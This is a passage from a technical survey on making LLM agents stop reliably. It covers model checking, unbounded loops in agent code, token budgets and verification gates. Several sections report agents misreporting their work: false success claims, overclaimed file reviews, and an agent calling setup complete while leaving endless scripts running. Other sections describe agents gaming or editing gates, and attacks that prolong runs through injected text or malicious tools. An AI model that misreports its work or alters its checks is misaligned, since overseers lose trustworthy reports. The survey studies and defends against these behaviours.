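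The same technique, an interval model, works for the booking agent. If each of its two success probabilities could be wrong by up to 0.1, its chance of ending within four steps would be between 73% and 95%.

Model checkers also round their results. Storm normally works to a precision of 0.000001. When Volk and colleagues relaxed this to 0.1, Storm computed a winning probability of 58% instead of 63%.

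### Agents with a stack

A stack can grow without limit, but cutting it off at some depth d makes the model finite. Each further level multiplies the number of possible configurations by roughly the number of kinds of frame, so the booking agent has almost 16 billion configurations at depth 20.

Most of these configurations never occur. Under all eight rules from the section on call stacks, a Search or Book frame can only be at the top, and every frame below it is a Trip frame. The agent can reach only 5d − 3 configurations from a single Trip frame without exceeding depth d, which is 97 for d = 20. A program that builds the model outwards from the starting configuration does not need to list the others.

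The model also needs an extra state, "Too deep", for runs that try to exceed the stack limit. If the program dropped those runs, it would miss the endless recursion in the agent where each Plan_Trip calls another. If no run reaches "Too deep", the limit has excluded none of the agent's possible runs, so the results also hold for an unlimited stack. For a query about k steps, a depth of k + 1 is enough if the stack starts with one frame and each step adds at most one.

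### Limiting the switches between agents

Two agents with their own stacks can together simulate a Turing machine, so no general procedure can decide what they will do. *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (Qadeer and Rehof, 2005) limits the number of switches between such stacks, not the number of steps. Only one agent moves between two switches, and the saturation method can compute every state that agent can reach, however long it runs. The checker does this for each stretch in turn, passing the shared control state to the next. With a fixed number of switches, there are only finitely many stretches to combine.

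A limit on switches also removes most of the orders in which agents can act. Two agents that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, of which only 830 involve four switches or fewer.

A fault found this way is a real fault of the model, but finding none doesn't rule out faults that need more switches. But if the controller allows at most four handovers between a planner and a reviewer, a check with four switches covers every run. The developer must also show that neither agent can run forever between handovers, for instance with the method of repeating heads.

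In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) use model checking while an agent designs how several agents will coordinate. The agent drafts a protocol from a description of their task, and counterexamples from TLA+, a language for specifying and checking concurrent systems, guide the repairs.

### Estimates from logs

The simplest way to estimate the chance of an overrun from logs requires no model of the agent. Suppose none of 300 logged runs took more than 30 steps. If the true chance of an overrun were 1%, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the chance of an overrun is therefore just under 1%. For n runs without an overrun, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such runs.

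This bound holds only for similar tasks and the same model, prompts and tools. It doesn't cover an attacker who looks for the one input that causes a loop. It also doesn't limit how long an overrun can last, so up to 1% of runs might never end. If the logs contain three runs on each of 100 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to behave alike, the 300 runs count as closer to 100 independent runs, which gives a bound of about 3%.

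Estimates for individual moves are even less certain. If the booking agent's success rates are 0.7 for searches and 0.8 for booking attempts, 30 runs contain about 54 searches and 38 booking attempts. The standard error of each estimated rate is then about 0.06, so an error of 0.1 would not be surprising.

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the agent has a main search tool and a backup, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both tools fail 1% of the time, but if both depend on the same airline server, they could fail together up to 10% of the time. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy that hold whatever the correlations.

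### Models learned from logs

Several recent tools build the whole model from logs, but a learned model may miss moves the real agent can make, so it can't by itself prove termination. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on the way the model is built. They first reduce every message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and arrange the logged runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. Every log is finite, so this tree has no cycles, and any agent modeled this way would appear to terminate.

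They then merge all nodes that have the same last activity. If a run went from "search" to "edit" and back to "search", the two "search" nodes become one and the model gets a cycle. This happens even if the agent's controller allows exactly two retries, because the merged state does not record the number of retries, so the model can contain impossible runs. Finally, they drop any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of a state, so the model can also lack real runs.

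The method works well for its intended purposes, predicting the next activity and detecting runs that are likely to fail. Across twelve public datasets, it produced models with 7 to 43 states, each in under a second. One model built from the runs of four language models on the same customer service tasks reproduced the activity sequences of all four. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the software around a language model shapes the structure of its runs more than the language model does. A developer who switches to another language model might therefore keep the arrows but should re-estimate the probabilities.

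They also calculate how many logs it takes to see every transition. If there are r transitions and each occurs in a run with probability at least p, then

(1/p) ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition occurred in only one run in 10,000, the formula would require about 69,000, and that transition might be the one that starts an endless loop.

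*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) merges nodes more cautiously. A language model sorts the agent's actions and observations into categories, and the Alergia algorithm then merges two nodes only if what follows them looks statistically similar. With enough data, Alergia could tell a first search from a third one, after which the controller gives up. But *ATLAS* uses 20 runs per task, and only about four of 20 booking runs would reach a third search and booking, too few to show a reliable difference.

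*Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds tests of whether a Markov chain fits the logs. In one experiment, the next state depended on the previous two, so a simple chain was the wrong model. Comparing predicted and actual completion times detected this in none of 15 sets of runs, but comparing the simple chain with one that remembers two states detected it in all 15. In another experiment, the predicted chance of success by each step was within 5.3 percentage points of the share of new runs that had succeeded by then. Those runs were synthetic and generated by Markov chains, so the result confirms that the method can recover a chain when there is one. Like ProbGuard, the method adds a small count to moves missing from the logs, so its chains can't reveal an agent that gets stuck.

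ProbGuard uses PRISM to check its learned chains while the agent runs. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent, using 30 runs per task to learn each chain. Without the monitor, 40.6% of runs became unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. When the monitor stopped every run whose predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90%, 2.6% became unsafe and 10.4% completed the task. When it warned the agent instead of stopping it, 14.1% became unsafe and 47.7% completed the task.

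Those 30 runs are far too few for a formal guarantee. To be 95% confident that the household models' probabilities are correct to within 0.1, Wang and colleagues would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. Even that guarantee would cover only sampling error, not errors from an abstraction that leaves out relevant parts of the agent's history.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no other study of probabilistic safety among those it included. Outside that set, it mentions AgentGuard, which learns and checks a Markov decision process while the agent runs. AgentGuard requires a developer to define the abstract states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them from logs and refines them with counterexamples.

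Another approach queries the language model directly instead of using logs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that gives the model a description of a state, reads the action it chooses and adds only the states that this action can lead to. Storm then checks the result. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PRISM on a smaller scale, to the text a model generates. The first tool works only if the model's choice depends on the current state alone. The booking agent sees its whole conversation, so its third search request may differ from its first even if the dates, fares and controller's state are the same.

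## Missing and ineffective limits in real agents

Most agent frameworks offer a step limit, but some published agents still contain loops that no limit covers. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 projects for such loops with IAL-Scan, a program that analyses an agent's source code without running it. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of those searched.

### How IAL-Scan works

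The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a path through the program that can lead back to its own start, does something costly or adds to stored data on each pass, and has no effective bound. An exit that depends on the model's reply or a tool's result does not count as a bound.

Searching the code for "while" statements would not find these loops reliably. Many such statements are harmless, and many agents loop without one. In LangGraph, for example, a developer adds one edge from the model's node to the tools' node and another edge back, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan therefore works in five stages:

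1. It records the loops, model calls, tool calls, updates to stored data, exits and limits in each project. Built-in knowledge of eight frameworks lets it treat a LangGraph edge or a handoff between agents like an ordinary loop or call.
2. It connects these records in a graph and looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. Any path that repeats must lie inside such a group, or consist of one node with an arrow to itself.
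3. It discards groups that the agent can't reach, that do nothing costly, or that match a harmless pattern, such as paging through search results.
4. For each remaining group, it works out what decides whether the loop continues and whether any limit applies to that decision or to the whole path.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates. It can only remove candidates, and only for reasons that the code supports, such as a finite limit that the earlier stages missed.

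The projects were Python applications with at least one star on GitHub and had 33 million lines of code in total. The first four stages found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers independently judged every report and confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%.

| Pattern | Confirmed faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
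| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

All 68 cases lack a strong bound, and most have other causes too, sometimes more than one. In 28 cases a tool's result controls the retries, in 26 the model's output controls the exit, and in 23 there is no exit. In 19 cases the stored messages or other data also grow on each pass, so every model call costs more than the last.

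AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, and LangGraph together account for 45 of the faults. Hou and colleagues do not say how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so this count may only reflect how many developers use these two.

### A loop inside a single node

One of the confirmed faults is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. Simplified, the code does this:

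```
while True:
    result = call_model(messages)
    if result has no tool call and no text:
        messages = messages + ["Respond with a real output."]
    else:
        return result
```

If the model returns text or a tool call, the function returns it. If the reply is empty, the function adds a corrective message to the history and calls the model again, without counting the attempts.

If the model returns an empty reply 2% of the time, independently at each call, the function makes 1.02 calls on average, and a developer would probably never notice the fault. But if something about one conversation makes every reply empty, the loop never ends, and the history grows by one message per call.

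LangGraph's own limit might not stop the loop. The function takes a state and a configuration, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, the whole loop runs within one super-step, so its model calls do not raise the framework's count. A safe version would return an error after, say, three failed attempts. Each visit to the node would then make at most three model calls, and the framework's limit would bound the number of visits.

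### Limits that exist but do not work

The opposite mistake is to limit an inner call but not the loop around it. Suppose Search_Flights is an agent with a limit of 10 turns, and Plan_Trip keeps calling it until an evaluator approves the fare. Each search ends within 10 turns, but Plan_Trip can start any number of them. The developer needs both limits, as with Microsoft's Harness.

Developers can also disable a limit. LangChain's AgentExecutor, an older way to run agents, limits the number of iterations. According to its documentation, turning this limit off could lead to an infinite loop.

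A third problem is a limit that the program can bypass, like the step counter that a failed step skips. Such bypasses are easy to overlook. The LiteRAG project, another of the confirmed cases, repeatedly prompts a model for a plan until it gets an acceptable one. The program calls the model again when it cannot parse a plan, because it ignores the error, and when it rejects a plan, because it resets the "success" flag. LiteRAG has no limit at all, but if a developer added a counter only for rejected plans, the loop could still run forever if the model kept producing plans that the program could not parse.

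Finally, a loop's only exit may depend on the model's output. The Bisheng loop in the first section ends when the model stops calling tools. Some conversations between agents end when a message matches a set phrase such as "TERMINATE". These exits usually work, which makes a missing limit hard to find by testing.

An effective limit can also be hard to find. All six rejected reports described real loops that had a limit. In one case the limit was the framework's default of three iterations, and in two others it was a counter outside the body of the loop. To reduce both problems, Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default budgets, apply them to the whole repeated path and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers.

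### What the counts leave open

The 91.9% precision is the share of IAL-Scan's reports that were correct, and it does not measure how many loops the tool missed. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues ran two other methods on the 264 projects with candidates. OpenAI's Codex, with three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68 known faults. GPT-5.5, reading up to 80 shortened files per project one at a time, found 23. The two methods also raised alerts at 239 other places, and manual review confirmed seven of these as faults that IAL-Scan had missed.

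So those 264 projects had at least 75 faults, and IAL-Scan found at most 91% of them (68/75). Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects for missed loops. Even if a check of 300 of them, chosen at random, found no faults, there could still be about 60 more faulty projects by the 3/n rule for logged runs.

The researchers also removed one component at a time to see what each contributes.

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Known faults found | False alarms |
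|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IAL-Scan | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without knowledge of frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the check for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check of limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

Removing knowledge of the frameworks raises the number of false alarms from 6 to 215. Removing the limit check makes surprisingly little difference, given that the definition depends on it. GPT-5.5 probably filters out candidates with a finite limit even without the check.

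The smaller differences in the table, losses of six to eight known faults, may be noise, because repeated runs of the full version varied by that much. Three runs found the same 340 candidates each time, but GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the known faults. The 272 false alarms in the last row are also uncertain, because they include 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 had discarded, and the paper describes manual review only of the 74 reports and the alerts from the other two methods.

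IAL-Scan does not run the agents, so none of the 68 faults was seen to cause an endless run. Hou and colleagues list excessive cost as a possible effect of 65 of them, but how often it would happen depends on the model and its inputs. The NVIDIA loop might be in use for years without ever making more than two or three calls in a row.

### Limits outside the configuration file

Another survey seems to show a far bigger problem. Liu checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub against rules derived from λ_A, the formal language described in the section on step limits, and found that 94.1% were "structurally incomplete".

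Most of these findings are unrelated to step limits. The checker reported an error in 282 files because the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) was empty, and in 51 because no model was named. The most common error, in 483 files, was a missing "terminate" tool, which the model could call to stop. Many agents, such as Codex, stop without one.

Liu then refined this last rule to recognise other ways of stopping. Of the 483 files, 300 belonged to frameworks that handle termination in their own code, and 95 set a maximum number of iterations. That left 88 files, or 10.5% of the total, with no visible way to stop. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of these are false alarms but does not report checking them manually.

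A configuration file is often only part of the agent. When Liu examined 50 of the errors by hand, 27 were correct, a precision of 54%. The other 23 were false alarms because Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing item. For step limits, 10 out of 14 were correct, or 71%. The main results list only one step-limit error in all 835 files, so the sample probably also included less serious warnings.

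Also reading the Python code removed 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. In a larger sample of 175 findings, precision rose from 51% to 100%. However, 75 of those findings came from CrewAI projects, and Liu inferred the correct answer for these from how the framework works instead of inspecting each file.

The 94.1% from this survey is the share of files that lack something the agent may get elsewhere, while the 0.7% from IAL-Scan is the share of projects in which a person confirmed a loop without a limit, so the two figures measure different things.

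### Prolonging a run on purpose

An attacker who cannot change an agent's code can still prolong a run through what the model reads, including web pages, shared documents, database records, error messages and the output of third-party tools. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested agents built on eight models, mostly from 2025, with text that suggested the task was unfinished. Simple fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. Texts adapted to each model multiplied it by 3.57 on average and by 25 in the worst case. Tasks with a clear end, such as mathematics problems, were harder to prolong than open-ended ones. The tools were simulated, so these figures describe the models' behaviour, not the cost to a real service.

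Attacks through tools can be much more expensive. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool server to draw six models into long series of calls. In the most extreme case, the average output per query rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. At $10 per million tokens, the cost would rise from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. The agents usually still gave the right answer, so checking only the answer would not reveal the attack. Other users of the same hardware would notice it, because the attack cut the speed of a normal task by about half. The experiments used an emulator and simple tasks that needed only one tool.

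Limits on tokens and tool calls bounded the damage but did not prevent it, because the attack used as much of the budget as it could. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. In one test, tool calls rose from 5 to the cap of 200, and the agent still completed its original task.

The further the limit is above the length of a normal run, the more extra steps an attacker can force. A booking that normally takes 4 steps can take 7.5 times as many under a limit of 30, and 1,250 times as many under a limit of 5,000. A generous limit wastes little computation only if few runs loop, and an attacker can make loops common. Token use can grow by an even larger factor, since the data sent grows with the square of the number of steps.

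A budget in tokens limits this cost directly. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, divide each task into a fixed plan and give every part of it a token budget based on normal runs. Retries and restarts do not renew the budget. A gateway outside the agent handles every model call in three steps:

1. It adds the length of the request to the maximum length of the reply and reserves that many tokens.
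2. If the remaining budget can't cover the reservation, it refuses the call.
3. After the reply arrives, it deducts the tokens actually used and releases the rest.

For example, suppose an agent has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens and tries to send a request of 4,000 tokens with a reply of up to 2,000. The gateway rejects the call because it could bring the total to 101,000. No call can use more than the tokens reserved for it, so the total never exceeds the budget. This avoids the small overrun that occurs when a controller counts tokens only after a reply.

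An agent that runs out of tokens partway through a task can continue only by drawing on a shared recovery pool. The controller fixes the pool's size and the number of recovery attempts at the start of the run, and nothing refills either.

Chen and colleagues compared this design with an agent that had the same plan, step limit and deadline but no token budgets. Both used the model Qwen3.8-Flash on simulated customer service tasks. Without an attack, both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

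| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool outputs | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 percentage points |
| Unneeded text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 percentage points |
| Repeated timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 percentage points |

The budgets saved 76.9% of the tokens in the first attack but only 5.1% in the third. The third attack was too weak to show much about how the design would handle a long loop, since it produced at most four errors per task and raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%. Across all strengths of the three attacks, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and only 21% to 31% without it.

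### Incidents in running agents

Most of this evidence comes from test environments. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about attacks through third-party skills, which are add-on instructions for agents.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-hand account of agents that ran continuously on a server with email, chat and shell access. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

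The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. Someone other than the owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A single query in the attack by Zhou and colleagues used roughly as many, so a run can last for days without using many tokens.

In another test, Ash responded to the same kind of request by setting up two background scripts, one to update a file and one to monitor it. Ash then reported that the setup was complete and finished its work on the request, but both scripts were infinite loops. A step limit would not have stopped them, because they made no model calls and ran outside the agent's loop. To bound them, the controller would have to put a time limit on every process the agent starts, including those that continue after its run ends.

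## Stopping without finishing the task

A step limit guarantees that a run ends, but the task may be undone, half done or badly done, and the agent's last message often doesn't show which. Finding out requires the controller to record why each run ended and something other than the agent to check the work.

### Five ways for a run to end

Bhardwaj and colleagues give every run one of five outcomes.

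| Outcome | What happened | Example for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The gate accepted the work | The airline's records show a ticket that fits the request |
| Halted | The budget ran out before the gate accepted anything | No fare fell below $500 |
| Paused | The run is waiting for a person | The user has not yet approved the purchase |
| Killed | Someone used the kill switch, or the agent changed a protected file | The agent edited the gate's price limit |
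| Error | The gate could not reach a verdict | The gate cannot read its own copy of the user's request |

Only a "done" result gives any information about the work. If the booking agent buys a suitable ticket at step 30 but reaches its limit before the gate checks the purchase, the run counts as halted even though the user has a flight.

"Halted" and "error" call for different responses, because more attempts won't help if the gate is broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate status, "indeterminate", for cases where nothing shows that the check ran on the right version of the work. The controller should then repeat the check instead of rejecting the work. Confusing faulty work with a faulty check also distorts statistics. At first, 24 of Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks confused the two, so 84 of 233 test cases were left out when calculating the gates' error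 rate, and the remaining cases gave a perfect score.

A halt can also hide a fault in the controller. In one of their loops, every run used up its attempts and halted, as the termination theorem predicts. The log showed four failed attempts, but the agent had never started work. The controller did not pass the agent's program a setting it needed to load its configuration, so the program exited each time with empty output. An attempt count therefore means little unless evidence independent of the log confirms that the attempts took place.

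A similar fault nearly produced a false finding about another company's product. In a comparison of four coding agents, one halted on every task while the other three finished at the first attempt. The controller had not given the halted agent permission to write files in the usual way, and the agent had saved its work in a private folder that the gate never read. The agent reported that it had created and verified the file. In the experiment's final version, all four agents completed all four tasks at the first attempt.

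### The agent's own word

Many controllers stop when the model replies without a tool call, and some programs then treat its final message as proof that the task is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer service runs. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. In telecom, where the simulated user could check the result, the figure was only 3%.

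These are shares of failures, and most runs succeeded. There were 616 false claims of success and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims were false, or about 12% for retail alone.

Agents' claims about long tasks can be much less reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

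### A model as judge

A second model can decide whether an agent should stop. Claude Code's /goal command sets a completion condition. After each turn, a second model checks whether the condition holds, and if it doesn't, Claude starts another turn. Anthropic recommends the command for work with a verifiable end state, such as code that compiles and passes its tests. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also advises setting an explicit limit on the number of tries, such as five.

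How well a judge performs depends on what it can see. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. After each change, a judge either kept it or restored the last accepted version. Each kind of judge handled three runs of six changes, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Who decides | Accepted changes that did not help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
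|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model that reads the page and the changes | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| A gate that measures sign-ups | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The gate's zero is guaranteed, because it accepts a change only if sign-ups rise. The judge also rejected 38% of the real improvements, since the page's text didn't show how users would respond. When the goal was a list of visible requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, the same judge accepted no useless changes. This was a small pilot, but the contrast supports Anthropic's advice to use a judge for goals it can verify.

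Judges can also accept an agent's claim of success too readily. Advani tested whether five models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, could tell false successes from real ones. The score was the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer service runs, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

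Hiding an agent's log from the judge that checks its work can help prevent early stopping. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a judge decided whether an agent had to regenerate faulty video clips. A plan and a "success" status from a tool were enough to make the judge accept some bad clips before the agent had tried to repair anything. When the judge could no longer see the log, 86% of the clips ended up correct, and it had misjudged the rest by eye.

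### A gate the agent cannot alter

Bhardwaj and colleagues require a gate that examines the work itself and never reads the agent's account of it. The gate's code and reference data must be in files the agent cannot change, and the controller checks those files after every attempt. Their soundness theorem states that if a run ends as "done", the log contains an accepting verdict for every node of the plan. The proof follows the controller's code:

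1. The controller marks a node as done at only one point, and only if the gate has just accepted the work.
2. It writes the verdict to the log before it reaches that point.
3. None of its conditions depends on the agent's messages, so a claim of success cannot take it there.
4. The whole run is done only if every node is done.

Step 4 differs slightly from the published procedure, which also returns "done" if it skipped some nodes as unnecessary. The theorem therefore covers only the nodes that ran.

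It also guarantees a verdict but not a correct one. If the booking agent's gate checks only that no ticket costs more than $500, an agent that buys nothing will pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this fault in a bookkeeping gate that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, which the prompt forbade but the gate did not check for. The repaired gate also requires the original transactions to be present.

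To measure how often the gates were wrong, researchers deliberately damaged work that the gates had accepted. This exposed 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions (mutants), which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptance.

But the repairs had targeted the same kinds of damage used in the test. Most of the test's mutants were blank files or filler text. Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the unchanged gates on a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such mutants (23.3%). Three of the 14 were legal documents with all the required headings and no text under them.

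The authors wrote the gates, the tasks and the methods of damage themselves, so neither rate is strong evidence about anyone else's gates. Still, the jump from 0% to 23.3% shows that a perfect score may mean only that the test can't find any new faults.

Gates also reject good work. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways to check the same web tasks, using programs that a model wrote in advance or a model's direct judgements. The programs accepted only 77.8% of the valid results, against 98.6% for the direct judgements, though they also accepted fewer of the failed results (3.5% against 31.7%). In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), an audit of checkers for coding tasks found 28 faults, of which 24 made the checkers reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. An agent whose correct work is rejected may use up its budget trying to fix it.

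A gate can also measure the wrong thing. Park and Choi's agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address. The gate accepted the change because sign-ups rose, but the judge rejected it because it let in unverified users.

One can combine the gate and the judge by accepting work only if both approve. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, however poor the judge is, the pair never accepts bad work more often than the gate alone, because everything the pair accepts has also passed the gate. However, the pair may reject more good work.

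### Retries let bad work through

Every rejected attempt gives the agent another chance to get bad work past the gate. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 2% of bad attempts, independently each time. If an agent makes ten bad attempts, the chance that the gate accepts one of them is

1 − 0.98¹⁰,

or about 18%.

Usually some attempts are good. In the section on stopping with probability one, 10% of the tasks are impossible and each attempt at the others succeeds half the time. The gate accepts all good work and 2% of bad work.

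| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 1.1% | 53.9% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 10.4% | 1.3% |

Agents complete almost no more tasks with 100 attempts than with 10. The extra attempts mainly turn correctly reported failures on impossible tasks into false successes, so limiting retries protects the quality of results as well as limiting cost.

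*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that accepted work is wrong when a controller retries until the gate accepts. The probability is b/s, where s is the chance that the gate accepts an attempt and b is the chance that an attempt is wrong and the gate accepts it. For a gate that accepts every good attempt and 2% of wrong ones, this is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%, if half of the attempts are good. If only 1% are good, it is 0.0198/0.0298, or about 66%.

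The formula also shows a limit of the theorem about combining a judge with a gate. Suppose the judge rejects half the good work and approves all the bad work that gets past the gate. If half the attempts are good, b stays at 0.01 but s falls from 0.51 to 0.26, so the share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 2% to 3.8%. The pair is no more likely than the gate alone to accept a given bad attempt, but the agent makes more attempts before one passes.

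*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) measured this effect on programming problems, accepting programs that passed unit tests. As a model was allowed more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong, because the easy problems were solved early and the hard ones remained. If accepting a wrong program is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

Real attempts are not independent. A deterministic gate returns the same result for identical work, so repeating the same bad attempt adds no risk. But an agent that reads why each attempt was rejected may learn to pass the gate without doing the task, and the 2% would then rise with each attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this possibility but have not measured it.

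Repeating an unreliable check on the same work carries a similar risk. If a faulty test passes bad work at random 2% of the time, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of ten runs will pass it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore recommends recording every run of a check, not only the one that passed.

### Stopping when the text stops changing

An agent that revises a draft could stop once further revisions make little difference. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tests this on a loop in which one model writes an answer and another criticises it. After each round, the controller converts the draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the distance from the previous draft as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The loop stops when this distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds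 in a row or after six rounds, whichever comes first.

For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the three distances after the first draft were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after four rounds. The table gives the averages for 60 test questions. With all six rounds, the answers scored 0.670 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
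|---|---|---|---|
| When the text stops changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the text or a judge's quality score stops improving | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| After the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |

The rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. The first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest. So the savings came from running fewer rounds, and there is no sign that the rule stopped the loop at a good moment. With the judge added, the loop used more tokens than running all six rounds, because the judge had to score every draft.

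These questions have short answers that a first draft often gets right, so revision might help more with longer texts. Choosing the best-scoring round for each question in hindsight raised quality by 0.115. That figure is probably too high, because the same noisy scores were used to choose the round and to measure its quality.

An earlier version of the project claimed to prove that the drafts converge. It treated each revision as a Banach contraction, a function that brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. Applying such a function repeatedly always leads to a single fixed point. The current paper drops this claim because nobody has proved that such a factor exists for a language model, and because a model can revise the same draft differently each time. In the experiments, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank in every round in only about 5% of runs.

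Even a valid proof would show only that the agent's text eventually stops changing, which can happen without the agent finishing its task. For example, a booking agent could write "No suitable flight yet" after every search and never book a flight.

### What a forced stop should leave behind

If the controller simply cuts an agent off, the next run may start from the beginning with the same budget and stop at the same place. The agent would then never complete a task that needs more than one budget.

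Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of the time limit for a written handover. With a 30-minute limit and a 3-minute reserve, the agent works for at most 27 minutes and has the last 3 to write its note. Adding the 3 minutes after the limit would be simpler, but it would raise the real limit to 33 minutes. The reserve must be less than half of the limit, so that most of the time goes to work. A killed run gets no handover, because someone who uses the kill switch wants the agent to stop at once.

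The gate may run past the time limit W, because an interrupted check gives no verdict. In the released software, the gate's own time limit is also W, so a run with a 30-minute limit can last up to an hour.

The booking agent's note could list the dates and airports it tried, the lowest fare it found and what it would try next. It should also say that the task is unfinished. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a rule that after a default maximum of five attempts, the agent must report the task as incomplete and not present the last attempt as a success.

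The agent writes this note, so it can contain the same false claims as any other final message. The controller should keep its own append-only log of tool calls, results and verdicts. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The last entry, which holds the final outcome, has no later entry to record its hash, and someone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash. A copy of the latest hash therefore has to be kept somewhere they cannot reach.

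A purchase needs a log entry with the booking identifier before the action and another entry after it. If the time limit interrupts Book_Flight before the airline replies, the next run can use the identifier to check whether the order went through or to resend it safely.

File edits are easier to handle because the controller can restore the last version that the gate accepted, as in Park and Choi's experiment. The controller cannot unsend an email, so the agent should send the itinerary only after the gate has confirmed the booking.
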